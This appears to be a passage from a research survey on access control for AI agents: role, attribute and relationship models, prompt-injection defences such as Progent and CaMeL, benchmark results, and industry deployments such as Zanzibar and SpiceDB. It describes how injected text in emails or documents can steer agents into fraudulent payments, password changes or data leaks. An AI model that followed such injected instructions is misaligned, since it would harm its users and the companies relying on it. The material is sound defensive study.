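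| Kodathala, AgentDojo banking tasks | None of 20 succeeded, for either of two models | None of 20 succeeded, for either model | Completed tasks fell from 100% to 80% when there was no attack |
| Zhu and Wang, 34 invented tasks with three models | Not measured with these models | 40 of 198 harmful or ambiguous requests led to unsafe drafts, and none took effect | 0 of 108 completed without review, and 36 became drafts |

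### Checks on tools and arguments

In Progent, a language model writes the rules from the user's request and can propose changes as the task proceeds. A solver determines whether each change narrows or widens the agent's permissions. Narrowing changes take effect automatically, while widening ones need approval. For the results in the table, the developers approved every change automatically, to imitate a careless user. Only 6% of the changes widened the permissions. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and every later widening, no attack succeeded.

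Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. Rules the developers wrote by hand stopped these attacks too.

The developers also tested a simpler defence, in which a language model chooses the tools for a task and removes the rest. This defence ignores the arguments of a tool call, so it can only allow or block a whole tool, as a role does. More attacks succeeded against it than against Progent, and the agent completed fewer tasks.

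*Bounded Agents* (2026) provides a partial outside check of Progent. It compares Progent, using hand-written rules, with the paper's own system on AgentDojo. No attack succeeded against either. Under attack, agents completed 59.7% of the banking tasks with Progent and 58.8% with the paper's system.

Kodathala's result for the eight scenarios follows almost directly from the set-up. The caller's role did not permit use of the dangerous tools, so the gateway denied every call to them. Kodathala acknowledges this and argues that the result is valuable because it was the same with all 15 models.

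In the AgentDojo test, the gateway's main rule allowed payments only to known payees. The gateway blocked seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and two password changes. However, no attack succeeded without the gateway either, so the test can't show that it reduced successful attacks. The rule also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee, which accounts for the whole fall from 100% to 80%. The percentage is therefore based on very few tasks.

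How much a check prevents also depends on the agent's model. With Claude Sonnet 4, Progent cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 6.8% to 0.5%, a much smaller drop in percentage points than in the main test.

Kodathala also used nine reconstructed incidents to measure how much checking the user's identity helps. The full gateway blocked all nine. Rules about arguments blocked only four when the gateway didn't verify who had sent each message. In the other five, an attacker posed as the owner and used a tool that the owner needs. A rule based only on the call has to allow that tool for both of them or for neither. Delegation tokens without rules about arguments blocked none, although their designers intend them to be used with a policy engine. Kodathala reimplemented both reduced designs rather than running the products they imitate.

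### Permissions derived from the request

Zhu and Wang's certificate lists the type of action, the resources and the limits that a request implies. It can only remove permissions. If Alice asks for a summary of this month's refunds, the agent may read those records but not export them, even if its scopes allow exports.

In the main test, language models wrote the certificates. The system accepted 40 unsafe drafts. In 24 of them, the amount was too large and the certificate had no adequate limit. In the other 16, a misleading tool description led the model to produce a draft that looked like an ordinary new record.

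None of these drafts took effect, but the certificates may not be the reason, because the underlying system already turned risky changes into drafts for review. In a separate test with 176 scripted tasks, no unsafe action took effect with the fixed scopes alone either.

Of the 108 legitimate requests, 67 failed because the model wrote a malformed call, not because they were denied. Zhu and Wang later applied a stricter rule to the same records. It would have rejected all 40 unsafe drafts but also cut the useful drafts from 36 to 15.

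The relationship-based version of the same idea is called intent-based access control (IBAC). Before the agent acts, a language model turns the user's request into OpenFGA tuples, and the enforcement point checks every call against them. MCP Dev Summit's *Allowed to is Not Enough* (2026) adds an earlier step that looks up the people and files in the request in trusted sources. If Alice asks the agent to send a report to a colleague, the tuple contains the colleague's address from the company directory rather than one from an email.

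*Intent-Based Access Control (IBAC)* (ERROR_0x06, 2026) claims that injected text can't cause an unauthorized action under its design. The design adds one language model call per request and about 9 milliseconds per check. The description gives no figures for attacks stopped or legitimate work blocked, so the claim rests on the design and not on a measurement.

Researchers at Cisco studied the earlier decision of which scopes a token should contain. In *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (2025), an authorization server uses a language model to compare an agent's task with the scopes it requests, and issues a token with only the scopes the task needs. *ASTRA* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) provides the test dataset, which pairs tasks with suitable and unsuitable requests. The test therefore compares the method's results with the correct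 matches, rather than with an undefended agent under attack. The method showed promise, but its limitations became clearer as tasks needed more scopes.

### No test compares the three models

None of these studies compares roles, attributes and relationships on the same tasks. Zhu and Wang include a table comparing the features of RBAC, ABAC and other mechanisms, but not their performance.

A fair comparison would give each access control model the same facts. If an attribute rule could use a list of known payees and a relationship check could not, the attribute rule would block more fraudulent payments, but only because of the list. The two closest comparisons, between whole-tool and argument checks and between gateways with and without a verified user, also give each side different facts. They support checking arguments and users but don't show which model does it best.

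### Harm from permitted calls

An agent can still cause harm with calls that the policy permits if the policy doesn't account for a relevant fact, even when every check uses the right resource and current data and applies the policy correctly.

| What goes wrong | Missing fact | RBAC | ABAC | ReBAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user did not ask for the call | The task and its limits | A temporary role for the task | A task record that the rule tests | A task as subject, with conditions for amounts |
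| Permitted calls add up to a forbidden result | Earlier calls, and the combinations to forbid | Partly, by keeping two roles out of one session | A total or a list of earlier calls | A tuple for each earlier call that matters |
| Untrusted text prompted the call | The origin of the instruction and the arguments | No natural place | A label on each value | A link from each value to its source |
| A permitted reader passes on data | The sources of the outgoing text, and its recipients | Coarsely, through the recipients' roles | A label that lists permitted recipients | Links from the text to its sources |

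Permission checks can allow actions that the user didn't request. Suppose Alice asks for a refund on one damaged item, worth 60 dollars, and the agent refunds the full 180 dollars. The larger refund still meets all six refund conditions. Databricks gives the example of an agent that may read a table and also grant others access to it. A role check allows both actions, even when the current job is only to read.

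A task record with a limit of 60 dollars would stop the larger refund, but writing that record correctly from Alice's words is hard. When Zhu and Wang asked three language models to interpret 55 requests, the models identified the type of action in 73 to 85% of cases but the resource limits in only 18 to 58%. Hingnikar and Aguiar write in *From Scopes To Intent* that inferring intent is not a solved problem. They work on authorization products for agents at Okta, so they have little reason to overstate the difficulty.

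Some limits can't be known when the user makes the request. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase". If the balance is 2,000 dollars, the right amount is 500 dollars, but nobody can put that number in a scope before the agent has read the balance. An attribute rule could compare the amount with a quarter of the balance, but someone would have to write the rule and a trusted component would have to supply the balance. *Beyond OAuth* proposes treating the user's concrete task as the grant, so that no permission remains once the task is done.

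IETF's *OAuth Mission* (2026), a draft extension, would give OAuth a separate record of the approved task. The record governs which tokens an agent can obtain, and revoking it stops the agent from getting new ones. The record is not used to evaluate individual actions, so the draft leaves the checking of consequential calls to a separate enforcement layer.

A company may want to let an agent read customer records and send email outside the company, but not do both in one task. Surapani and colleagues count the lack of limits on such combinations among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization. *Bounded Agents* uses scopes that list prohibited combinations, and Noyan proposes similar prohibitions alongside role limits and a classifier that identifies the task.

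A relationship graph can also enforce a known combination:

```
type tool
  relations
    define barred: [task]
    define can_send: [task] but not barred
```

Before the runtime returns a customer record to task 9, it writes `tool:external_email#barred@task:9`. Later checks deny external email for that task if they use current data.

The company still has to think of each combination in advance. With 40 tools there are 780 possible pairs and 9,880 sets of three, and most are harmless. Parallel calls are also a problem because, according to Zhou and Zhang, the guarantee in *Bounded Agents* assumes that the system decides on calls one at a time. The guarantee also assumes that the listed restrictions are adequate.

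**Untrusted origin.** Zhou and Zhang distinguish text that supplies a fact from text that grants authority. Suppose Alice asks the agent to send a report to the company's contact at a partner firm. The agent may take the contact's address from a trusted directory. If a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in someone else, following it would require a new permission, which the document has no authority to grant.

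Restricting the form of an answer doesn't solve this. In another of their examples, a workflow asks a source whether it can release a draft, and the source may answer only "yes" or "no". A "yes" is enough to send out confidential data, so the system also has to check whether that source may approve the release.

RBAC can respond only in coarse ways, such as deactivating the refund role as soon as the agent reads a customer's email. A permission check also can't stop an attack that produces no tool call. If a hostile email leads the agent to tell Alice that a customer has already received a refund, the enforcement point has nothing to check. *Progent* excludes such attacks from its scope.

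**Passing on what was read.** Permission to read a document doesn't always include permission to send it. As with a saved summary, the enforcement point has to check whether each recipient may read each source. A message based on six documents and sent to three people would need 18 checks, which is easy if the system knows which six documents were used.

The company can also lose a restriction when it translates a policy into a credential. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows the agent to send one summary to one person, but the system issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service validates the credential correctly but cannot enforce the narrower permission.

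### More facts or a different mechanism?

Some researchers and vendors attribute these gaps to missing data. Auth0 records the user's intent in a relationship store as permissions for one request, and Ibrahim and Li argue that representing delegation as relationships allows more precise limits than static tokens do. Zhu and Wang accept that existing mechanisms can enforce a request's limits once someone has represented them, but they think a way to derive those limits is missing.

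With this approach, a company can keep its decision service and add a check without rebuilding the agent. If the added facts can only narrow existing permissions, a mistake in them does limited damage. For example, a certificate that wrongly includes exports gives no export access to an agent whose scopes exclude them. But if the scopes include exports, the mistake leaves the original gap open.

Others argue that permission to make a call is the wrong place to control what happens to data afterwards. Information-flow control attaches restrictions to the data itself and carries them through each computation. In a simple version, combining two values *a* and *b* gives:

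```
readers(result) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)
trusted(result) = trusted(a) and trusted(b)
```

Suppose the agent writes a message using a trusted contract that only Alice and Carol may read and an untrusted email that Alice, Bob and Carol may read. The message is untrusted, and only Alice and Carol may receive it. A rule can then block the agent from sending it to Bob or using it as the reason for a refund.

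Zhou and Zhang describe two systems that work this way. CaMeL separates planning from the processing of data. It derives the steps from the user's request, and an interpreter tracks which values depend on which others. A customer's email could supply an order number, but it couldn't add a step that sends the customer list elsewhere. Fides tracks restrictions on secrecy and trustworthiness as the agent works.

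The extra precision has drawbacks. According to *Progent*, CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and reduces the number of tasks it completes, while Fides requires someone to label data sources in advance. Progent competes with both systems, but these drawbacks follow from how they work. Strict tracking would also block some legitimate requests, so a company needs access rules for when untrusted data may influence an action and when confidential data may leave.

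The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the missing facts come from different places. The enforcement point can record the task and the earlier calls itself, so adding these facts closes the first two gaps to the extent that anyone can state the limits. The other two gaps depend on what happens between calls. When a language model reads an email, an order and a price list and then writes "180", the enforcement point receives the number but not a record of which text it came from. It can treat everything the agent wrote after reading the email as untrusted, which blocks a lot of legitimate work, or it can rely on a system that tracks the data more closely. Surapani and colleagues want each decision to use records of both who delegated what and where the content came from. Attribute rules and relationship checks can test the record of where content came from, but they can't create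 it.

Until such records are reliable, a company also has to limit what a wrongly permitted call can do. Hingnikar and Aguiar quote Karl McGuinness's advice to "lead with containment" when nobody knows in advance what steps an agent will take, and to treat the description of its task more as a record than as a guarantee of safety. For the refund agent, that means keeping the $250 and $1,000 limits even if a language model has judged that Alice wanted the refund.

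## Who uses these systems, and how have they been extended to agents?

Google built Zanzibar for its social network, Google+, whose users needed to share with chosen groups without accidentally exposing anything to others. Until then, Google's product teams had handled authorization separately and often inconsistently, according to Oso's *From Google to Airbnb*, a report of a discussion with Zanzibar's creator, Abhishek Parmar. Parmar told Oso in an interview that the scattered logic was hard to audit and debug. But when a single authorization service fails, nothing else works. Parmar advises Oso, which sells an authorization engine, so he has an interest in the case for centralising.

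By 2019, hundreds of Google's applications used Zanzibar, including Calendar, Drive and YouTube. Pang and colleagues reported its size:

| Measure | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Relationship tuples | More than 2 trillion, in close to 100 terabytes |
| Namespaces, each with its own relations and rewrite rules | More than 1,500 |
| Requests from applications | More than 10 million a second |
| Servers | More than 10,000, in several dozen clusters |
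| Locations with a full copy of the data | More than 30 |
| Availability | Above 99.999% over three years |

Most of these uses were much smaller than the totals suggest. Two trillion tuples across 1,500 namespaces is an average of about 1.3 billion each, but the median namespace had about 15,000. An ordinary database can easily store that many, so at least half of the namespaces were too small to need Zanzibar's scale. They had more to gain from sharing one well-tested set of checks.

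Applications also used Zanzibar to read stored tuples, not only to check permissions. An application might read tuples to show a user who has access to a file, or to prepare a change. In a week in December 2018, reads peaked at 8.2 million a second and permission checks at 4.2 million.

These figures describe online services used by people, so they aren't evidence about agents, but they help estimate the load agents would create. If each refund call takes four checks and an agent makes a call every 1.70 seconds, the pace Lilienthal and Hong measured, about 1.8 million support agents would have to work at once to reach Google's peak. Document search needs far more checks per request. At 500 checks per question, 8,400 questions a second would reach the same peak.

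### Why Reddit and Quizizz changed systems

Zanzibar inspired Airbnb's Himeji and Carta's AuthZ, according to Auth0's podcast episodes *Himeji* and *AuthZ*, with engineers from the two companies. Reddit and the school quiz platform Quizizz later adopted SpiceDB, and their engineers have described the change in more detail.

Reddit's advertising team needed a new authorization system in the summer of 2019. As its engineers explain in AuthZed's *Reddit Ads Implements Scalable Sharing Capabilities using SpiceDB*, no open-source version of Zanzibar was available yet and they couldn't spend a year building a full graph, so they built a simpler system they call "sharded RBAC". It worked well until brands wanted to share advertising material with agencies, which required permissions across several businesses that the system couldn't define. It also limited each business to 1,000 permissions to protect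 performance. The largest businesses had only 20 to 30 in 2019, but they reached the limit as Reddit added features.

The team chose SpiceDB partly because it could process many checks in one request. Before relying on it, they ran it alongside the old system and investigated every difference in their results. In most cases SpiceDB was right, and the old system had been returning wrong answers that nobody had noticed. For the comparison, the team temporarily wrote permission data to both systems and copied existing data into SpiceDB. They first ran every check with full consistency, then introduced ZedTokens to reduce delays once they trusted the results.

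Quizizz had trouble with quizzes that belonged to many collections, and with passing access from a class to a co-teacher and on to the class's other material. Both involve chains of relationships, like the one that connects Alice to order 447. Quizizz ran SpiceDB in parallel with its existing system for about two weeks and found very few differences between them. About 99% of checks took less than 20 to 30 milliseconds.

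The main problem appeared when Quizizz added teachers from the Brazilian state of Paraná. Its software sent a separate write for each teacher, using an operation that at the time deleted any existing tuple and created it again. The writes conflicted, and database load and SpiceDB's response times rose sharply. Quizizz fixed this by sending many relationships in one write. A company that starts thousands of agent tasks at once, each with its own grants, should plan for the same problem.

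Reddit's account is on the website of SpiceDB's developer, and Quizizz published its own. Both teams were satisfied, so neither account shows how often such migrations fail. The accounts are more useful as descriptions of the engineering work than as recommendations of the product.

### One fact in two databases

A company that adopts a relationship graph usually keeps some of the same facts in its main database. Artie Shevchenko, who worked with Zanzibar at Google and now works with SpiceDB at the design company Canva, discusses the consequences in AuthZed's *The Dual-Write Problem in SpiceDB* (2025). Suppose account 12 moves from the north team to the south team. The application updates the customer database but then fails to update the graph. The north team can still issue refunds for the account, and the south team can't.

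The two systems can't share a transaction, so the application can't simply make both changes succeed or fail together. It can reduce the danger by changing the order:

1. Delete the old relationship from the graph.
2. Update the main database.
3. Add the new relationship to the graph.

If a step fails, the graph grants too little access rather than too much, but Shevchenko notes that this holds only for schemas without negation. The refund schema contains `but not blocked`, so if the application deleted the tuple that blocks Carol and the next step failed, she could issue a refund while the main database still listed her as blocked.

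Even without negation, two simultaneous changes can produce a wrong grant. Suppose one administrator moves account 12 to the south team while another moves it to the west team. Both requests delete the north team's tuple. The customer database records south, then west, and each request then adds its team to the graph. Every write succeeds, but the database lists only the west team while the graph lets both teams issue refunds.

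Shevchenko's team at Google handled this with a job that compared the two systems several times a day and corrected the differences. It could process data for at least 100 million users in a couple of hours. Failed writes and simultaneous changes usually caused tens or hundreds of errors a day. The number was very high only when the code that copied the data had a bug.

The job corrected errors from any cause, but it used a lot of resources and an error could last for hours. If the job ran every six hours, an agent making a call every 1.70 seconds could use a wrong tuple about 12,700 times before the next run. A consistency token wouldn't help, because it makes the service use recent tuples and the most recent one is wrong.

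A faster method is to save a message in the main database, in the same transaction as the change. A separate program reads the message, compares the affected relationships in both systems and corrects the graph. Waiting a few seconds before the comparison avoids most conflicts between simultaneous changes, and repeating the comparison an hour later catches nearly all the rest. But if a developer adds a new way to change an account and forgets to save the message, no comparison takes place.

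Another option is to raise a version number with each change to an account's team and have the program refuse to replace a newer value in the graph with an older one. This prevents errors from failed writes and simultaneous changes, but it is complicated to build. It also does not reveal when a bug in the code has made the two systems disagree.

OpenFGA describes an adopter, the compliance platform Openlane, that writes tuples within the same transaction boundary as the data they protect, and concludes that the two stay consistent. That follows only if both changes commit together. When the graph is a separate service, the main database can roll back its transaction after the service has accepted the tuple. Openlane's other result, a drop in the time its slowest list requests take from about 8 seconds to less than one, is easier to accept.

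### Attribute rules at Uber

*Attribute-Based Access Control at Uber* (Cao, 2023) describes a service called Charter that stores Uber's access policies centrally and sends them to the company's other services. Each of those services evaluates the policies itself, using a shared software library. It doesn't have to contact a central decision service for each check, although it may have to fetch attributes from elsewhere.

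Uber's original policies named an actor, an action and a resource. They couldn't limit support staff to the payment details of customers in a certain region, because they identified each payment profile by an arbitrary number unrelated to the region. They also couldn't require someone to belong to several groups at once. Uber therefore added an optional condition to each permission, written in Google's Common Expression Language. By July 2023, 70 Uber services used these attribute-based conditions. Evaluating an expression takes a few microseconds, not counting the time to fetch its attributes.

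Uber, for example, uses these rules with Kafka, a system that passes messages between services through named topics. Uber has thousands of topics, too many for the small Kafka team to manage a policy for each. A separate service, uOwn, already recorded who had which role on each topic, either directly or through the organisational hierarchy. Uber wrote a single rule that lets an employee manage any topic's policies if they belong to a group with the "Develop" role on that topic. A small program gets those groups from uOwn and supplies them as an attribute.

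Uber calls this attribute-based access control (ABAC), and the rule does test an attribute. But uOwn has to follow the hierarchy to get the attribute's value, much as Zanzibar follows a relationship graph. A company that calls its system ABAC may therefore depend on stored relationships as much as one that uses SpiceDB.

Uber's policies can name employees, customers and software services as actors, so they could also name an AI agent, though Cao doesn't discuss agents. Each request has only one actor, so the policy would need a separate attribute for the agent's user.

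### Why Vanta decided not to build its own

Vanta, which sells software for managing security compliance, decided against building an authorization service like Google's or Airbnb's. Agarwal (2026), in *How we built authorization as a platform*, explains that Vanta started with a few fixed roles and a library that checked each request to its interface. Larger customers then wanted access to follow their business units and the owner of a security control to see the tests connected to it. Developers added database queries and special cases to the checks until there were hundreds of rules that were hard to test or explain. Other services couldn't reuse the rules because they were part of one interface.

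Agarwal writes that AI has made code easier to write, but someone still has to model an authorization system's relationships, handle unusual cases and keep the service correct for years. Zanzibar and Himeji each took years to build, and Vanta had promised its customers new features, so it adopted Oso's engine instead of building its own.

Vanta decided against building such a service because of the cost, but it kept the idea of relationships. Its new policies combine roles across an organisation with roles on particular resources. For example, the owner of a control automatically becomes an owner of the tests linked to it. For similar reasons, Reddit chose a smaller system over a full graph in 2019, but by the time it outgrew that system, it could adopt an existing product.

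Vanta still had a lot of work to do after buying an engine. A simple change could require updates to the application's checks, the policy, the copied data and the tests. Making these updates in the wrong order could temporarily give users access they shouldn't have. Vanta built its own software around the engine to handle most of these steps. It also generates permission tables from the policies, so a product manager can see what each role allows without reading code.

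Agarwal says the actor behind a request to Vanta may now be a user, a service or an agent, but postpones describing the changes needed for agents.

### ChatGPT and company documents

AuthZed says OpenAI uses its managed service, AuthZed Dedicated, for apps in ChatGPT. These apps let ChatGPT search a company's files in services such as Google Drive and Box. OpenAI needed to reproduce each service's permissions so that employees would see only files they were allowed to read. AuthZed reports that the system has processed more than 37 billion documents and serves over 5 million business users.

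OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* confirms that apps give ChatGPT access to files in other services, and says this access is protected by OAuth permissions, encryption and administrator controls. The account of AuthZed's part in this comes from the company itself, which quotes an unnamed member of OpenAI's technical staff. The claim that OpenAI is a customer is credible, because a vendor would have much to lose by inventing such a detailed story. The claims about accuracy and performance are weaker, because AuthZed gives no error rates or response times.

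The story is evidence that a relationship-based service can support document retrieval for a very large AI product, but it doesn't show how well such a service controls actions like refunds.

AuthZed announced official support for retrieval and agents in 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that companies can use it to filter documents before indexing them, remove forbidden search results, and sync permissions with other platforms. In the same article, AuthZed's chief executive, Jake Moshenko, claims that only SpiceDB can provide the scale that AI needs. Google's figures weaken this as a general argument, because even at Google the median namespace was small. Scale matters more to OpenAI when it chooses a product than to a company with one support agent.

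### Products that check agents' actions

Auth0 developed the product behind OpenFGA, released it as open source, and continued to offer Auth0 FGA as a hosted service. In Auth0's *Access Control in the Era of AI Agents*, Carla Urrea Stabile argues that agents strain all three models. An agent's role may have to change from moment to moment, and a runtime that starts a new container for each step can lose the attributes that rules depend on. Relationship checks must be fast because an agent may make dozens of calls for one request.

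The point about attributes is the most useful of these. A company can address it by storing the task's user and limits outside the container, as in the refund example, but many early projects don't. Speed is less of an obstacle, since 36 checks in a row would take about a quarter of a second at the median latency Ibrahim and Li measured for OpenFGA.

Other vendors check actions against policies without storing a relationship graph as their main feature. Biometric Update's *Runtime authorization becomes the next layer of AI agent security* reports three announcements from around July 2026:

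- Delinea, which sells tools for managing privileged accounts, is adding checks on agents' tool calls, database queries and commands. A policy can allow an action, block it or send it to a person for approval. Delinea can also supply a credential for one task and withdraw it afterwards.
- Nuggets introduced a product that considers an agent's identity, its delegated authority, the company's policy and the current context.
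- Neo, a new company with 100 million dollars in funding, first looks for software with agent features across a company, then applies policies to its tool calls and data transfers.

Employees may use agents in browser extensions or developer tools that the security team doesn't know about and so doesn't check. Neo's approach addresses this gap, which a better policy can't close.

The table compares the agent features of these products by the model they use and the public evidence for them.

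| Product | What it can check for agents | Closest model | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFGA and Auth0 FGA | Agents, tasks, tools and documents | ReBAC, with conditions | Published schemas, and tests with synthetic data |
| SpiceDB and AuthZed's services | Documents and other resources | ReBAC, with conditions | AuthZed's account of its work for OpenAI |
| Amazon's AgentCore | Tools and their arguments | ABAC, with rules in Cedar | AWS's documentation |
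| Delinea | Tool calls, queries and commands | ABAC | A product announcement |
| Nuggets | Delegated authority and context | ABAC | A product announcement |

The classification of Delinea and Nuggets is approximate because the announcements describe which factors the policies use, not how the products compute a decision. An announcement also shows only that a vendor sees demand. Documentation is better evidence because a developer can test whether the feature works as described, but it doesn't show that anyone relies on the feature.

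### Gateways and separate engines

Michael Schwartz, chief executive of the identity company Gluu, argues that a gateway in front of the tools, like the one in AgentCore, is not enough. He told an MCP conference in 2026 that checking only at the gateway means trusting all traffic beyond it, according to Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through*. He would put a policy engine in each service, and prefers Cedar because software can analyse its rules.

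Uber's design already evaluates policies inside each service, which suggests that Schwartz's proposal is practical for a large company. Schwartz acknowledges that security staff have more records to combine, because every engine produces its own log of decisions. For a refund, a second check in the payment service would catch calls that bypassed the agent's gateway, but only if the request still identified Alice and her task.

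### What a shared interface makes easier

Reddit's migration was simpler because its applications already sent permission checks through one internal interface. The team kept that interface and replaced the system behind it, so they only had to change the checks in one place. They could also log every decision in a common format. Vanta's problem was that its rules existed only inside one part of its software.

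The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN standard provides such an interface, so companies don't have to design their own. An enforcement point that uses AuthZEN could send the same request about Alice's refund to an attribute engine and a relationship service, then compare the responses before switching from one to the other.

However, the standard covers the access request and the decision, while much of the work at Reddit and Canva concerned the data used to make that decision. A company that changes engines still has to translate its policies, copy its existing relationship data and keep two databases consistent.

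AuthZEN's support for agents is also less settled than its basic interface, since COAZ, its profile for MCP tool calls, is still a draft.
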